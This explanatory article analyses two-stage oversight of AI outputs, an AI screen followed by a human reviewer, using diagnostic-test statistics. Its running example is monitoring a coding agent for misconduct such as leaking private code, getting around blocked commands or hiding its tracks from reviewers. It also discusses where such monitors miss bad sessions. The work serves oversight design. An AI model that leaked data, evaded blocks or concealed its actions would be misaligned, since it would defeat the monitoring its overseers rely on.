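# Serial and parallel review of AI outputs: a sensitive AI screen followed by a specific human reviewer

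## What are serial and parallel review?

Serial review and parallel review are two ways to combine the verdicts of two imperfect judges into one decision. Epidemiologists developed them for medical tests, where a cheap test often comes before an expensive one. The same arithmetic applies when an AI model and a person check the work of another AI system. The *screen* is the model that examines every output and flags some of them. The *reviewer* is the person, usually an expert, who judges after it. Both look for *bad outputs*, which are outputs or actions that the oversight is meant to catch, such as a false statement in a medical summary or a command that deletes a customer's files.

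Suppose a company's engineers give 10,000 tasks a week to a coding agent, an AI system that writes code and runs commands on its own. Each task produces a log, and there are too many logs for people to read. Another model reads them all and flags those in which the agent seems to have done something it shouldn't have, such as copying private code to a public website or getting around a blocked command. A security engineer then reads the flagged logs and decides which need action. OpenAI monitors its internal coding agents in roughly this way. The second reviewer is usually a person, which is the expensive option, but it can also be a model, as in Anthropic's two-stage classifier.

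### Measuring one judge

Suppose 100 of the 10,000 sessions are bad. The screen flags 95 of those and 990 of the 9,900 good ones.

| | Session is bad | Session is good | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen flags it | 95 | 990 (false alarms) | 1,085 |
| Screen leaves it | 5 (misses) | 8,910 | 8,915 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

A flag is a "positive" in the medical sense, meaning a sign that something is wrong. *Sensitivity* is the share of bad outputs that a judge flags, here 95 of 100, or 95%. *Specificity* is the share of good outputs that a judge leaves unflagged, here 8,910 of 9,900, or 90%. *Prevalence* is the share of all outputs that are bad, here 1%. The biostatistician Jacob Yerushalmy introduced the terms sensitivity and specificity in 1947. Both measures are useful because they don't change with prevalence, at least as long as the bad outputs stay of the same kind.

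The security engineer cares more about another number. *Positive predictive value* is the share of flagged outputs that are in fact bad: 95 of 1,085, or just under 9%. That means opening eleven or so logs for every bad one. This figure does depend on prevalence:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

If a tenth of the sessions were bad, about half of the same screen's flags would be correct. When bad outputs are rare, the predictive value depends far more on specificity than on sensitivity. Raising the screen's sensitivity from 95% to 100% increases the predictive value only from 8.8% to 9.2%, while raising its specificity from 90% to 99% increases it to 49%. *Time for a diagnostic sea-change* (Gass, 2020) makes the same point about tropical diseases close to elimination, where at 2% prevalence nearly half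 the positives from a test with 98% specificity are false.

*Overall accuracy* is the share of all verdicts that are correct, here 9,005 of 10,000, or 90%. It is a poor guide because it averages sensitivity and specificity, weighted by how common bad and good outputs are. At 1% prevalence it almost entirely measures specificity, so a screen that never flagged anything would score 99%.

We can calculate these figures only if we know which sessions were really bad. Medical researchers learn who really has a disease from a reference standard, a better test whose results they treat as the truth. For instance, Kosack, Shanks and colleagues (2017), in *HIV misdiagnosis in sub-Saharan Africa*, checked the results of six African testing sites against those of a specialist laboratory in Antwerp. A company monitoring its agents seldom has a comparable test, and the number of misses, five in the table,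 is the hardest figure to obtain.

### Two rules for combining two judges

An output counts as bad under the *serial rule* only if both the screen and the reviewer flag it, and under the *parallel rule* if either does. Epidemiologists call the serial rule "believe the negative" and the parallel rule "believe the positive" (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024, *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*). The nicknames refer to how each rule treats *discordant outputs*, those on which the screen and the reviewer disagree. The serial rule counts all of these as good, and the parallel rule counts them all as bad. The two rules give the same result for all other outputs.

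The outputs that both judges flag are a subset of the outputs that each judge flags, so the serial rule can never catch more bad outputs than the less sensitive judge would alone, or raise more false alarms than the more specific judge would alone. The parallel rule catches at least as many bad outputs as the more sensitive judge and raises at least as many false alarms as the less specific one. The sensitivity and specificity of the two stages combined are called the *net sensitivity* and *net specificity*.

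The security engineer who makes the final decision on flagged logs is applying the serial rule. The engineer never sees the five bad sessions that the screen misses, so even careful review can't catch them. This is the reason to put a sensitive screen before a specific reviewer, who can correct the screen's false alarms but not its misses.

HIV testing is the classic example. A false diagnosis means a lifetime of needless treatment, and a missed one leaves a person untreated and able to pass the virus on. *Country adoption of WHO 2019 guidance on HIV testing strategies and algorithms* (Fajardo, Lastrucci and colleagues, 2023) describes guidance that the first test should be the most sensitive and the later tests the most specific. WHO's *Preventing HIV misdiagnosis* (2023) gives modelled results for 100,000 people, 1% of whom are infected. If a diagnosis requires two positive tests in a row,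 the programme wrongly diagnoses about 47 uninfected people and misses 10 infected people. Requiring a third positive result reduces the false diagnoses to about one and raises the misses to 12. It also increases the total cost by less than half a percent, because most people take only the first test. Laboratories run about 102,000 first tests in either case, while the number of third tests rises from 382 to 1,035.

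That gain depends on the tests making errors on different people. WHO asks countries to check, before they buy, how often candidate products give false reactions to the same samples, since a confirmatory test with the same weakness will repeat the first test's error. Epidemiologists call this *conditional dependence*, which means that among samples with the same true status, one test's result still predicts the other's.

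Real HIV programmes are not purely serial, because they do not immediately accept a negative second test after a positive screen. WHO guidance classes discordant results as inconclusive and has the person come back after 14 days. *HIV Diagnostic Testing*, a teaching resource for clinicians from the National HIV Curriculum, explains that American laboratories go further and run a third test for the virus's genetic material. The screening test can detect a viral protein that appears some days before antibodies do, whereas the confirmatory test detects only antibodies, so its negative result may be wrong in a recent infection. WHO does warn against a looser arrangement, the tiebreaker, in which a third test settles a disagreement in favour of a diagnosis. In one study that it cites, tiebreakers accounted for 123 of 129 false positives. An oversight team faces the same problem when its reviewer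 clears a session that the AI screen flagged with high confidence. The team can close the case or ask for another look, which makes the process no longer strictly serial.

### The order of testing and the rule for combining results

The word "serial" has two meanings in the medical literature. Fanshawe and colleagues use it for a sequence in which the result of one test determines whether the next is done, whereas in parallel testing everyone gets every test. A veterinary study, *Disease Progression and Serological Assay Performance in Heritage Breed Pigs* (2023), uses "in series" for the rule that an animal is positive only if both tests are positive, regardless of their order.

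The order in which tests are run and the rule for combining their results can vary separately. Böttcher, D’Orsogna and Chou (2025), in *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*, sort Covid antibody surveys by both, and find none that ran tests one after the other and treated a positive on either test as a positive result. Pokharel, White and colleagues (2022), in *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis*, give an example of that combination from tuberculosis.

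| | Second test only where the first leaves the answer open | Both tests on everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Positive if both tests are positive | Covid survey in Norrbotten County, Sweden | Covid survey in Slovenia |
| Positive if either test is positive | Tuberculosis: a genetic test for suspected cases with negative microscopy | Covid survey in three South African communities |

The terms "serial" and "parallel" can mislead even people who know the field. Staff at two of the sites that Kosack and colleagues studied ran two rapid tests on each client at once and called this parallel testing. But only clients who tested positive on both went on to a confirmatory test, so the diagnostic rule was serial.

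Within each row of the table the accuracy is the same, because the laboratory skips the second test only where its result could not change the verdict. Böttcher and colleagues show this algebraically for independent tests. The workload, however, differs. In the coding example, a reviewer who works after the screen reads 1,085 of the 10,000 logs under the serial rule. Under the parallel rule the reviewer can skip only the sessions that already have a flag, and must read the other 8,915. The parallel rule therefore saves the reviewer very little time when flags are rare, which is probably why the serial rule and the sequential order are so often given the same name. From here on, "serial" and "parallel" refer to the rule.

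The claim that order does not affect accuracy holds only if knowing the first verdict would not change the second. A chemical assay meets this condition, but a human reviewer who knows that the AI flagged every log in the queue may not.

*Confidence-based routing* fits neither rule. The AI's verdict stands wherever it is confident, and a person decides the rest. Fanshawe and colleagues describe a similar design in medical testing, "believe the extreme", in which only people with an indeterminate first result take the second test. Under confidence-based routing, the reviewer cannot approve a good output that the AI has confidently judged bad, whereas a reviewer under the serial rule can.

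### Detecting harm and approving release

A company might use an AI model to draft replies to customers and release a draft only when both the screen and a person approve it. This is the serial rule for releasing drafts, because both must agree, but the parallel rule for detecting bad ones, because one objection is enough to stop a draft. It gives the person much more to read than the engineer in the coding example, who examines only flagged sessions. With the same screen and 10,000 drafts, the person would have to read the 8,915 that the screen approved, while the engineer reads the 1,085 that it flagged.

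Economists have studied the same structure in organisations. *Human fallibility and economic organization* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) compares a hierarchy, in which a project needs approval at two levels, with a "polyarchy", in which a second reviewer can still approve a project that the first rejects. If each reviewer independently approves a good project with probability *p*₁ and a bad one with probability *p*₂, the hierarchy accepts good projects with probability *p*₁² and bad ones with probability *p*₂². The polyarchy accepts them with probabilities *p*₁(2 − *p*₁) and *p*₂(2 − *p*₂). With *p*₁ at 0.9 and *p*₂ at 0.2, the hierarchy accepts 81% of good projects and 4% of bad ones, and the polyarchy accepts 99% and 36%. If the task is to detect bad projects, the hierarchy is the parallel rule, with a net sensitivity of 96% and a net specificity of 81%. The polyarchy is the serial rule, because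 a project fails only if both reviewers reject it.

*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) applies this model to AI systems that vote on whether to merge a piece of code or release an answer. In that paper, a "type-I" error is accepting a bad proposal. In medical statistics, a type I error is a false positive, which in AI oversight means flagging a good output. The term can therefore refer to opposite mistakes, depending on which decision counts as positive. From here on, a positive is always a judgement that an output is bad.

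### More accurate than what?

Whether a sensitive screen followed by a specific reviewer "raises accuracy" depends on whether the pair replaces the screen alone, a reviewer who sees everything, or a reviewer with the same hours and no screen. The answers can differ widely, as in a Covid example from Pokharel and colleagues. They modelled 100,000 people, 20,000 of them infected, and assumed that a rapid antigen test (sensitivity 70%, specificity 97%) and a slower laboratory PCR test (90% and 98%) err independently. Using PCR only to confirm positive rapid tests takes 16,400 PCR tests. The last row below extends their example by using those 16,400 tests on people chosen at random and counting everyone else as uninfected.

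| System | Infections found | False alarms | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid test alone | 14,000 | 2,400 | 91.6% |
| Rapid test, then PCR on the positives | 12,600 | 48 | 92.6% |
| PCR for everyone | 18,000 | 1,600 | 96.4% |
| PCR for 16,400 people at random | 2,952 | 262 | 82.7% |

The two-stage system's overall accuracy is only one point higher than the rapid test's, because it removes nearly all the false alarms but also misses 1,400 infections that the test caught. Comparing the system with the screen alone shows what the second judge contributes. Under the serial rule, the only improvement the second judge can make is to remove false alarms, and it adds some misses in the process.

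Compared with PCR for everyone, the same system loses almost four points and misses 5,400 more infections, though it still has far fewer false alarms. The screen causes these losses, because people it fails to flag never get the better test.

The comparison at equal effort favors two-stage review much more than the other comparisons do. With the same number of PCR tests, the two-stage system finds more than four times as many infections as random testing. In the coding example, the 1,085 logs in the screen's queue contain 95 bad sessions, while a random sample of the same size would contain about 11.

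To make the question usable, we therefore need to fix the prevalence and the reviewer's hours, name the alternative, and count misses and false alarms separately. The right alternative depends on what the organisation does now. A company that has never read its agents' logs, and would not have paid for full review, loses nothing by falling short of it. A hospital whose doctors check every AI-written note would give up full review if it showed them only the flagged notes, so it has to compare the proposed process with full review.

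## What does the theory predict if screen and reviewer err independently?

Suppose that the reviewer in the coding example, if given all 10,000 sessions, would flag 80 of the 100 bad ones (a sensitivity of 80%) and leave 98% of the good ones unflagged (a specificity of 98%). The reviewer is less sensitive than the screen but more specific. To predict their combined performance, we also need to know how often they err on the same outputs. The usual starting assumption is that they err independently.

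Independence here means conditional independence, which Ausvet's online calculator, *Sensitivity and specificity of two tests used in parallel or series*, describes as each test keeping the same sensitivity and specificity whatever the other test's result. So the reviewer flags 80% of the bad outputs that the screen caught, and would also flag 80% of those that it missed. The two still tend to agree overall, because both flag bad outputs more often than good ones. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, equate the assumption with an idealised setting in which neither the person nor the AI sees the other's answer. Even then, their errors may not be independent, since some outputs can be hard for everyone. Independence gives a baseline that anyone can work out by hand, but Fanshawe and colleagues call it a strong assumption, and later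 sections look at how badly it fails.

### The four formulas

Under the serial rule, the screen flags 95 of the 100 bad outputs and the reviewer flags 80% of those 95, so together they catch 76. A good output becomes a false alarm only if both wrongly flag it. The screen wrongly flags 10% of good outputs and the reviewer wrongly flags 2% of those, so the net false alarm rate is 0.2%.

Under the parallel rule, a bad output goes unflagged only if both judges miss it, which happens to 20% of 5%, or 1%, of bad outputs. A good output stays unflagged only if neither judge flags it, which happens to 98% of 90%, or 88.2%, of good outputs.

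Writing Se₁ and Sp₁ for the screen's sensitivity and specificity, and Se₂ and Sp₂ for the reviewer's, we get:

| | Net sensitivity | Net specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Serial rule | Se₁ × Se₂ = 76% | 1 − (1 − Sp₁)(1 − Sp₂) = 99.8% |
| Parallel rule | 1 − (1 − Se₁)(1 − Se₂) = 99% | Sp₁ × Sp₂ = 88.2% |

Böttcher and colleagues show that the same reasoning works for any number of judges. Sensitivities multiply along a serial chain, so every added stage lets more bad outputs through. If a second reviewer, also 80% sensitive, had to confirm each of the first reviewer's flags, net sensitivity would fall from 76% to 61%.

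### Limits that hold whatever the dependence

Some of the formulas' predictions hold even if the judges' errors overlap. Serial review flags only the outputs that both judges flag, so its net sensitivity is never higher than that of the less sensitive judge, and its net specificity is never lower than that of the more specific judge. Parallel review flags every output that either judge flags, so its net sensitivity is never lower than that of the more sensitive judge, and its net specificity is never higher than that of the less specific judge.

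There are also limits on the other side, which Böttcher and colleagues take from the Boole–Fréchet inequalities in probability theory. Simple counting gives the same answer. The screen misses 5 bad outputs and the reviewer would miss 20. Between them they miss at most 25 different ones, so the serial rule must catch at least 75.

| | Bad outputs caught, of 100 | False alarms, from 9,900 good outputs |
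|---|---|---|
| Serial, independent errors | 76 | 20 |
| Serial, any dependence | 75 to 80 | 0 to 198 |
| Parallel, independent errors | 99 | 1,168 |
| Parallel, any dependence | 95 to 100 | 990 to 1,188 |

In this example, the independence assumption hardly affects how many bad outputs the serial rule catches, because the screen misses so few. It greatly affects the number of false alarms. If the screen also flags every good session that the reviewer would wrongly flag, the serial rule raises 198 false alarms, ten times the prediction and as many as a reviewer who reads everything. The company would still save reading time, but the screen would no longer prevent any of the reviewer's false alarms.

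Mastrianni, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics*, took radiologists' existing verdicts on 119 mammograms with cancer and 271 without, and calculated how the results would have changed if an AI model had first removed the images it scored as low-risk. The radiologists alone had a sensitivity of 76.3% and a specificity of 76.8%. At a threshold where the AI had a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 50%, the combination had a sensitivity of 69.7% and a specificity of 88.2%. Both results are within the limits. The formulas for independent errors would have predicted 64.9% and 88.4%, which is too low for sensitivity but almost exactly right for specificity.

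### Why order changes the cost and not the verdict

Under the serial rule, an output is flagged only if both judges flag it, so their order doesn't matter as long as the first verdict doesn't influence the second. If the engineer read all 10,000 sessions first, the engineer would flag 278 of them (80 bad and 198 good), and the screen would then flag 76 of those bad sessions and about 20 of the good ones. The same sessions would be flagged if the screen went first.

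The two orders differ greatly in cost. Suppose the model costs five cents a log and the engineer's time costs ten dollars a log. Putting the screen first costs $500 for the screen and $10,850 for 1,085 reviews, while putting the engineer first costs $100,000 for the reviews and about $14 for the screen.

In general, the cheapest serial order starts with the judge that costs less per output *cleared*, because each cleared output avoids the cost of a second review. The screen clears 89% of outputs and the reviewer would clear 97%, so if both cost the same per output reviewed, starting with the reviewer would be cheaper. Under a strictly serial rule, the standard advice to put the sensitive test first does not make the final verdict more accurate. The advice makes sense because the sensitive test is usually cheaper, and because many programmes re-examine cases where the second test contradicts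 the first, so a sensitive first test can keep more true cases under consideration.

How much work the screen saves depends almost entirely on its specificity when bad outputs are rare. Mastrianni and colleagues give the share of cases that never reach the reviewer as

share removed = Sp₁ × (1 − prevalence) + (1 − Se₁) × prevalence

which is 89.15% in the coding example, close to the screen's specificity of 90%. If the engineers could raise that specificity to 95% without losing sensitivity, the queue would shrink from 1,085 sessions to 590.

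*Evaluation of nine HIV rapid test kits* (2015), a Nigerian study, compared running two tests on everyone, with a third to resolve disagreements, against running the second test only when the first did not settle the result. Sensitivity and specificity were identical under both procedures in nine of the ten combinations listed. For one pair of kits, the second procedure reduced the cost from $2.20 to $0.99 per person. However, running tests one after another takes longer, and Böttcher and colleagues note that laboratories may still prefer to run slow tests at the same time.

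All of this assumes that a reviewer's verdicts stay fixed when the share of bad outputs changes. Mastrianni and colleagues think that is unlikely for radiologists, who change how readily they call a case suspicious when disease becomes more common among the cases they read. Nearly 9% of the outputs in the engineer's queue are bad, compared with 1% in the full stream, and a later section examines how this difference affects a reviewer.

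### The running example in full

Independence lets us sort all 10,000 sessions by who would flag them.

| Flagged by | Bad | Good | Share bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 76 | 20 | 79% |
| Screen only | 19 | 970 | 1.9% |
| Reviewer only | 4 | 178 | 2.2% |
| Neither | 1 | 8,732 | 0.01% |

Each way of organising the review counts different rows as bad. The serial rule counts only the first row, and the parallel rule counts the first three. The screen alone counts the first two, and a reviewer who reads everything counts the first and third.

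| System | Bad outputs caught | False alarms | Reviews needed | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serial | 76 | 20 | 1,085 | 99.56% |
| Reviewer alone | 80 | 198 | 10,000 | 97.82% |
| Screen alone | 95 | 990 | 0 | 90.05% |
| Parallel | 99 | 1,168 | 8,915 | 88.31% |
| Flag nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 99.00% |

Compared with full human review, the serial rule catches 4 fewer bad outputs but avoids 178 false alarms and 8,915 reviews. That is a very good trade for most companies, which is why the arrangement is so popular.

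False alarms fall, even though the reviewer is no more careful than before, because the screen removes most good sessions before the reviewer sees them. The reviewer's flags are correct 29% of the time on the full stream and 79% of the time in the queue. The second figure follows from Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, which is easiest to apply using odds. A session starts with odds of 1 to 99 of being bad. The screen flags bad sessions 9.5 times as often as good ones (95% against 10%), so its flag multiplies the odds by 9.5. The reviewer's flag multiplies them by 40 (80% against 2%). After both flags the odds are 380 to 99, or 79%. Multiplying the two factors is valid only if the errors are independent. If the reviewer tends to be fooled by the same good sessions as the screen, the second factor is smaller than 40.

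The parallel rule catches 23 more bad outputs than the serial rule but also raises more false alarms. Of those 23, 19 come from treating everything the screen flags as bad. The reviewer's 8,915 readings add only the other 4, or one for every 2,200-plus readings, along with 178 extra false alarms.

### Why accuracy misleads when bad outputs are rare

The serial rule has the highest accuracy in the table but catches the fewest bad outputs of the four reviews. Doing no review has the second-highest accuracy, more than a percentage point above that of an engineer who reads every log and finds 80 of the 100 bad sessions.

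At 1% prevalence, accuracy measures little besides specificity. Flagging nothing makes 100 mistakes, all of them misses, so it scores higher than full human review, which makes 218 mistakes but only 20 misses. Accuracy improves whenever a change removes more false alarms than it adds misses. Moving from the screen alone to the serial rule therefore raises accuracy by a large amount, because it removes 970 false alarms and adds 19 misses. Whether the serial rule is actually better depends on what those 19 sessions contained, and the next section assigns a weight to those misses.

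Meehl and Rosen (1955), in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, argued that a psychological test is efficient only if it produces more correct decisions than the base rates alone would. By that standard, full human review of the coding agent is inefficient, and so is the screen on its own. The serial rule passes, but only while prevalence stays above about 0.26%. If 10 sessions in 10,000 were bad, the rule would catch 7 or 8 of them with 20 false alarms. Its accuracy would then be 99.78%, below the 99.90% for flagging nothing, though few people would conclude from this that the company should stop reviewing sessions.

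The same effect can lead a company to choose the wrong screen. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) describes two AI judges for detecting safety violations, which Meta tested on 1,000 examples, 8.3% of them violations. One judge missed 20 violations and the other missed 36. The judge that missed 36 had fewer false alarms, so it scored higher on accuracy (90% against 85%) and on F1, a common measure that combines sensitivity with positive predictive value.

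Collot and colleagues recommend *balanced accuracy*, the plain average of sensitivity and specificity, which does not change with prevalence. For the coding example it is 93.6% for the parallel rule, 92.5% for the screen, 89.0% for the reviewer and 87.9% for the serial rule, the reverse of their order on ordinary accuracy. Balanced accuracy suits Collot and colleagues' purpose, which is to compare how often different AI models misbehave. But using it to choose the best review means counting one miss as much as 99 false alarms, because it gives the 100 bad sessions as much total weight as the 9,900 good ones. A company may not agree with that weighting.

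### The same number of reviews

Suppose a company has time for only 1,085 reviews. If it picked the sessions at random, the sample would contain about 11 bad ones, and the engineer would catch about 9 of them and raise 21 false alarms. If the screen chose the sessions, the engineer would catch 76 bad ones and raise 20 false alarms.

The ratio between the two has a simple form. Of all the bad outputs, a random sample puts in front of the reviewer only the share that the reviewer has time to read, here 10.85%. The screen's queue puts 95% of them there. The reviewer's own sensitivity affects both cases equally and cancels out, so the gain is

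gain at equal effort = Se₁ / share of outputs flagged = 0.95 / 0.1085 ≈ 8.8

To match the serial rule by random reading, the engineer would have to get through 9,500 sessions.

Even a poor screen passes this test. The share of outputs flagged is an average of the screen's flag rates on bad and good outputs, weighted by how common each is, so the gain is above 1 for any screen that flags bad outputs more often than good ones.

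Under the independence model, extra review hours would do more good on sessions that the screen flagged and the engineer cleared than on unflagged sessions. Suppose the company has time for about 990 more reviews. If the engineer spends them on unflagged sessions chosen at random, the expected catch is less than half a bad session, because only 5 of the 8,915 unflagged sessions are bad. If a second engineer of the same ability instead rechecks the 989 flagged sessions that the first engineer cleared, they would catch about 15 of the 19 bad ones. The total caught would rise from 76 to 91, and false alarms from 20 to 39. Böttcher and colleagues' formulas give similar results for a majority vote among the screen and the two engineers, with 94 catches and 43 false alarms, but that vote would require someone to read the unflagged sessions as well.

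That prediction is more doubtful than the others. It assumes that a second engineer is as likely to catch the 19 bad sessions that one competent engineer thought harmless as any other bad sessions. If the agent hid its tracks well in those logs, the second engineer will probably clear many of them too. Reading random unflagged sessions also has a benefit that the catch count leaves out, because it is one of the few ways to learn how many bad sessions the screen misses.

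### When bad outputs are more common

The ranking by accuracy is a product of the 1% prevalence. With the same screen and the same reviewer it changes as follows:

| System | 1% bad | 10% bad | 50% bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serial | 99.56% | 97.42% | 87.90% |
| Reviewer alone | 97.82% | 96.20% | 89.00% |
| Screen alone | 90.05% | 90.50% | 92.50% |
| Parallel | 88.31% | 89.28% | 93.60% |
| Flag nothing | 99.00% | 90.00% | 50.00% |

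At 10% the four reviews keep their order, but flagging nothing drops to fourth place. At 50% the order of the four reviews is reversed. The serial rule still raises only 10 false alarms, but it now misses 1,200 bad outputs.

The reversal comes from the outputs on which the two judges disagree. Counting a group of outputs as bad raises accuracy only if more than half of them are bad. At 1% prevalence, about 2% of the outputs that just one judge flags are bad, so it is most accurate to count them all as good. At 10% prevalence the share is still only 18% to 20%. At 50% it is about two thirds, so it is most accurate to count them all as bad. In this example the serial rule is the most accurate of the four up to a prevalence of 31%, and the parallel rule is from 34%. Between those prevalences, it is most accurate to follow the reviewer whenever the two disagree. The screen alone is never the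 most accurate. This fits a general result, cited by Böttcher and colleagues, that of the 16 possible ways to combine two yes-or-no verdicts, the efficient ones are the serial rule, the parallel rule and one of the two judges alone.

Campagner and colleagues prove a more general version that doesn't require independence. It covers any procedure that accepts the verdict when the person and the AI agree. Such a procedure is more accurate than both of them exactly when the AI is wrong in most cases where the procedure follows the person instead, and the person is wrong in most cases where it follows the AI instead. For the serial rule to be more accurate than both, most outputs flagged only by the screen must be good, and so must most outputs flagged only by the reviewer. Once bad outputs are common enough, this stops being true and a second stage can lower accuracy. At 50% prevalence, putting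 the screen in front of the reviewer lowers accuracy from 89.0% to 87.9%. Fanshawe and colleagues report that research in the 1980s had already found combinations of tests in which the additional test made the overall result worse.

The advantage at equal effort shrinks as well. The screen's queue yields 8.8 times as many catches as random reading at 1% prevalence, 5.1 times at 10% and 1.8 times at 50%, where the screen flags more than half of all outputs. At 50%, the serial rule also needs more reviews than the parallel rule (5,250 versus 4,750). The two workloads are equal at a prevalence of 47%, according to Böttcher and colleagues' formula.

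In many test sets, half the outputs are bad, a higher rate than most companies see from their coding agents. Bad outputs are hard to find, and a set with few of them gives a poor estimate of sensitivity, so Collot and colleagues describe the ideal test set as balanced. Mastrianni and colleagues discarded images without cancer until about 30% of the remaining images showed cancer. A team that tested its two-stage review on a balanced set and compared overall accuracy would find the parallel rule best and the serial rule worst. At a prevalence of 1% in deployment, that ranking would reverse. The team can avoid this problem by taking only sensitivity and specificity from the test set, then calculating the expected misses and false alarms at the prevalence it faces in deployment.

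## Which rule is best when a miss costs more than a false alarm?

Accuracy counts a miss and a false alarm equally, but few security teams would consider them equally bad. If the engineer wrongly flags a harmless session, someone loses an hour or two. If nobody notices a session in which the agent published private code, the company may spend months dealing with it. When the two mistakes do different amounts of harm, the best rule depends on the ratio of those amounts.

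### The sessions on which the judges disagree

Both rules flag every session that the screen and the reviewer both flag, so they differ only on sessions where the two disagree. The screen flags 989 sessions that the reviewer clears, and the reviewer would flag 182 that the screen does not flag.

Take any group of outputs, some bad and some good. Flagging the whole group costs one false alarm for each good output in it, and leaving it costs one miss for each bad output. Flagging is therefore cheaper when

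share of the group that is bad > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the right-hand side is one half, the same value as when rules are judged by accuracy. If a miss is as bad as 20 false alarms, the right-hand side is 1/21, or 4.8%.

Of the 989 sessions that the screen flags and the reviewer clears, 19 are bad (1.9%) and 970 are good, so flagging them is worthwhile only if a miss costs more than about 51 false alarms. Of the 182 sessions that only the reviewer would flag, 4 are bad (2.2%), so the threshold for flagging them is about 45. The serial rule is therefore best when a miss costs less than about 45 false alarms, and the parallel rule is best when it costs more than about 51. Between those points, the best rule is to follow the reviewer alone, flagging the 182 but not the 989.

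The table gives the total cost of each system's mistakes, counted in false alarms.

| System | A miss costs 20 | A miss costs 48 | A miss costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serial | 500 | 1,172 | 2,420 |
| Reviewer alone | 598 | 1,158 | 2,198 |
| Screen alone | 1,090 | 1,230 | 1,490 |
| Parallel | 1,188 | 1,216 | 1,268 |

Balanced accuracy put the parallel rule first in this example because it counts a miss as 99 false alarms, well above the switch.

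The switching points also depend on prevalence. If 10% of sessions were bad, the parallel rule would be best once a miss was five times as bad as a false alarm. If 0.1% were bad, a miss would have to be more than 500 times as bad. A team therefore needs to know both the prevalence and the relative harm of the two errors to choose between the rules. It may also want different rules for different dangers, since deleting a customer's files does far more harm than getting around a minor restriction.

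Some medical guidelines rest on an unstated assumption that a miss and a false alarm do equal harm. Böttcher and Felder's *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* discusses European advice from 2013 against non-invasive heart tests for patients whose probability of coronary disease is below 15% or above 85%. The reasoning was that the tests are wrong about 15% of the time, so at those extremes testing would produce more wrong diagnoses than not testing. Böttcher and Felder point out that this implies treating a healthy patient does as much harm as failing to treat a sick one.

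The economists Sah and Stiglitz reached the same criterion in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1985), the paper behind their well-known 1986 article, by asking what an organisation should do with a project that gets a "mixed review" from two evaluators. A hierarchy rejects such projects and a polyarchy accepts them, so the polyarchy earns more exactly when projects with mixed reviews make money on average. With the approval rates used earlier (90% for good projects and 20% for bad ones), 18% of good projects and 32% of bad ones get a mixed review. If good and bad projects are equally common and have equal stakes, the hierarchy does better. If good projects are twice as common, the polyarchy does slightly better. The polyarchy rejects a project only when both evaluators object, so it is the serial rule for detecting bad projects. As usual, the case for requiring two objections is stronger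 when bad projects are rarer.

### When a second judge makes things worse

When a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, having an engineer confirm the screen's flags raises the total harm from the equivalent of 1,490 false alarms to 2,420, even before counting the engineer's pay. The engineer's review prevents 970 false alarms but adds 19 misses, which are as bad as 1,900 false alarms.

Hershey, Cebul and Williams were among the first to study this systematically. In *Clinical Guidelines for Using Two Dichotomous Tests* (1986), they compared ten strategies that differ in which tests a doctor orders, whether the tests are done together or in sequence, and what the doctor does when the results disagree. In *The Importance of Considering Single Testing When Two Tests Are Available* (1987), they proved that for any two tests, in series or in parallel, there is some probability of disease at which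 using both is no better than using one. In the coding example, one judge is best only in a narrow range, when a miss is as bad as 45 to 51 false alarms. The range is wider when outputs flagged only by one judge are much more likely to be bad than those flagged only by the other, as happens when one judge's verdicts are much more informative.

### The price of review time

So far the engineer's time has been free. Suppose instead that each review costs $10, as before, and that each false alarm costs $100, because the team suspends a harmless agent and investigates. The cheapest arrangement then depends on the cost of a miss as follows:

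| Cost of one miss | Cheapest arrangement |
|---|---|
| Below about $170 | No review |
| About $170 to $4,500 | Serial |
| About $4,500 to $26,700 | Screen alone |
| Above $26,700 | Parallel |

The screen alone was never the best choice when reviews were free. Once reviews cost money, it is best over a wide range of miss costs, because the parallel rule requires the engineer to read 8,915 unflagged sessions to find 4 more bad ones. Each of those 4 costs about $22,000 in reading and about $4,500 in extra false alarms. A company in this range should act on every flag automatically, for instance by suspending the agent, and save its engineers' time. If suspending an agent by mistake cost more than $100, the serial rule would stay cheapest up to a higher cost per miss.

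Böttcher and Felder find a similar progression in prostate cancer testing. They consider three tests, including one based on the protein PSA (sensitivity 91%, specificity 40%) and one based on a related protein, hK2 (sensitivity 51%, specificity 78%). They account for the cost and discomfort of each test, and in this example they assume that treatment helps a man with cancer almost three times as much as it harms a man without cancer.

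| Probability of cancer before testing | Best procedure |
|---|---|
| Below 12% | Neither test nor treat |
| 12% to 27% | Treat if both hK2 and PSA are positive |
| 27% to 44% | Use PSA alone |
| 44% to 63% | Treat if either is positive |
| Above 63% | Treat without testing |

On accuracy alone, some combination of tests always does at least as well as PSA by itself. PSA alone is still the best choice in the middle range because it is cheap and spares the patient a second test. The order of the tests also changes, so that fewer patients need a second one. hK2 goes first if both tests must be positive, and the more sensitive PSA test goes first if one positive is enough.

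### Where to set the screen's threshold

Most AI screens produce a score, and the team chooses the score above which the screen flags an output. A lower threshold catches more bad outputs and lengthens the queue. To see the trade-off, suppose that the screen's scores for good and bad sessions follow two bell curves of equal width, placed so that one threshold gives the familiar 95% sensitivity and 90% specificity. Under the serial rule, other thresholds would give:

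| Screen's specificity | Screen's sensitivity | Reviews | Bad sessions caught | False alarms | Cost of each extra catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 73% | 172 | 58 | 2 | $33 |
| 98% | 81% | 279 | 65 | 4 | $190 |
| 95% | 90% | 585 | 72 | 10 | $500 |
| 90% | 95% | 1,085 | 76 | 20 | $1,500 |
| 80% | 98% | 2,078 | 79 | 40 | $4,700 |

The last column shows the added cost of reviews and false alarms per added catch, compared with the row above (or with no reviews, for the first row). If a miss costs $2,000, the team should lower the threshold as far as the fourth row but not to the fifth.

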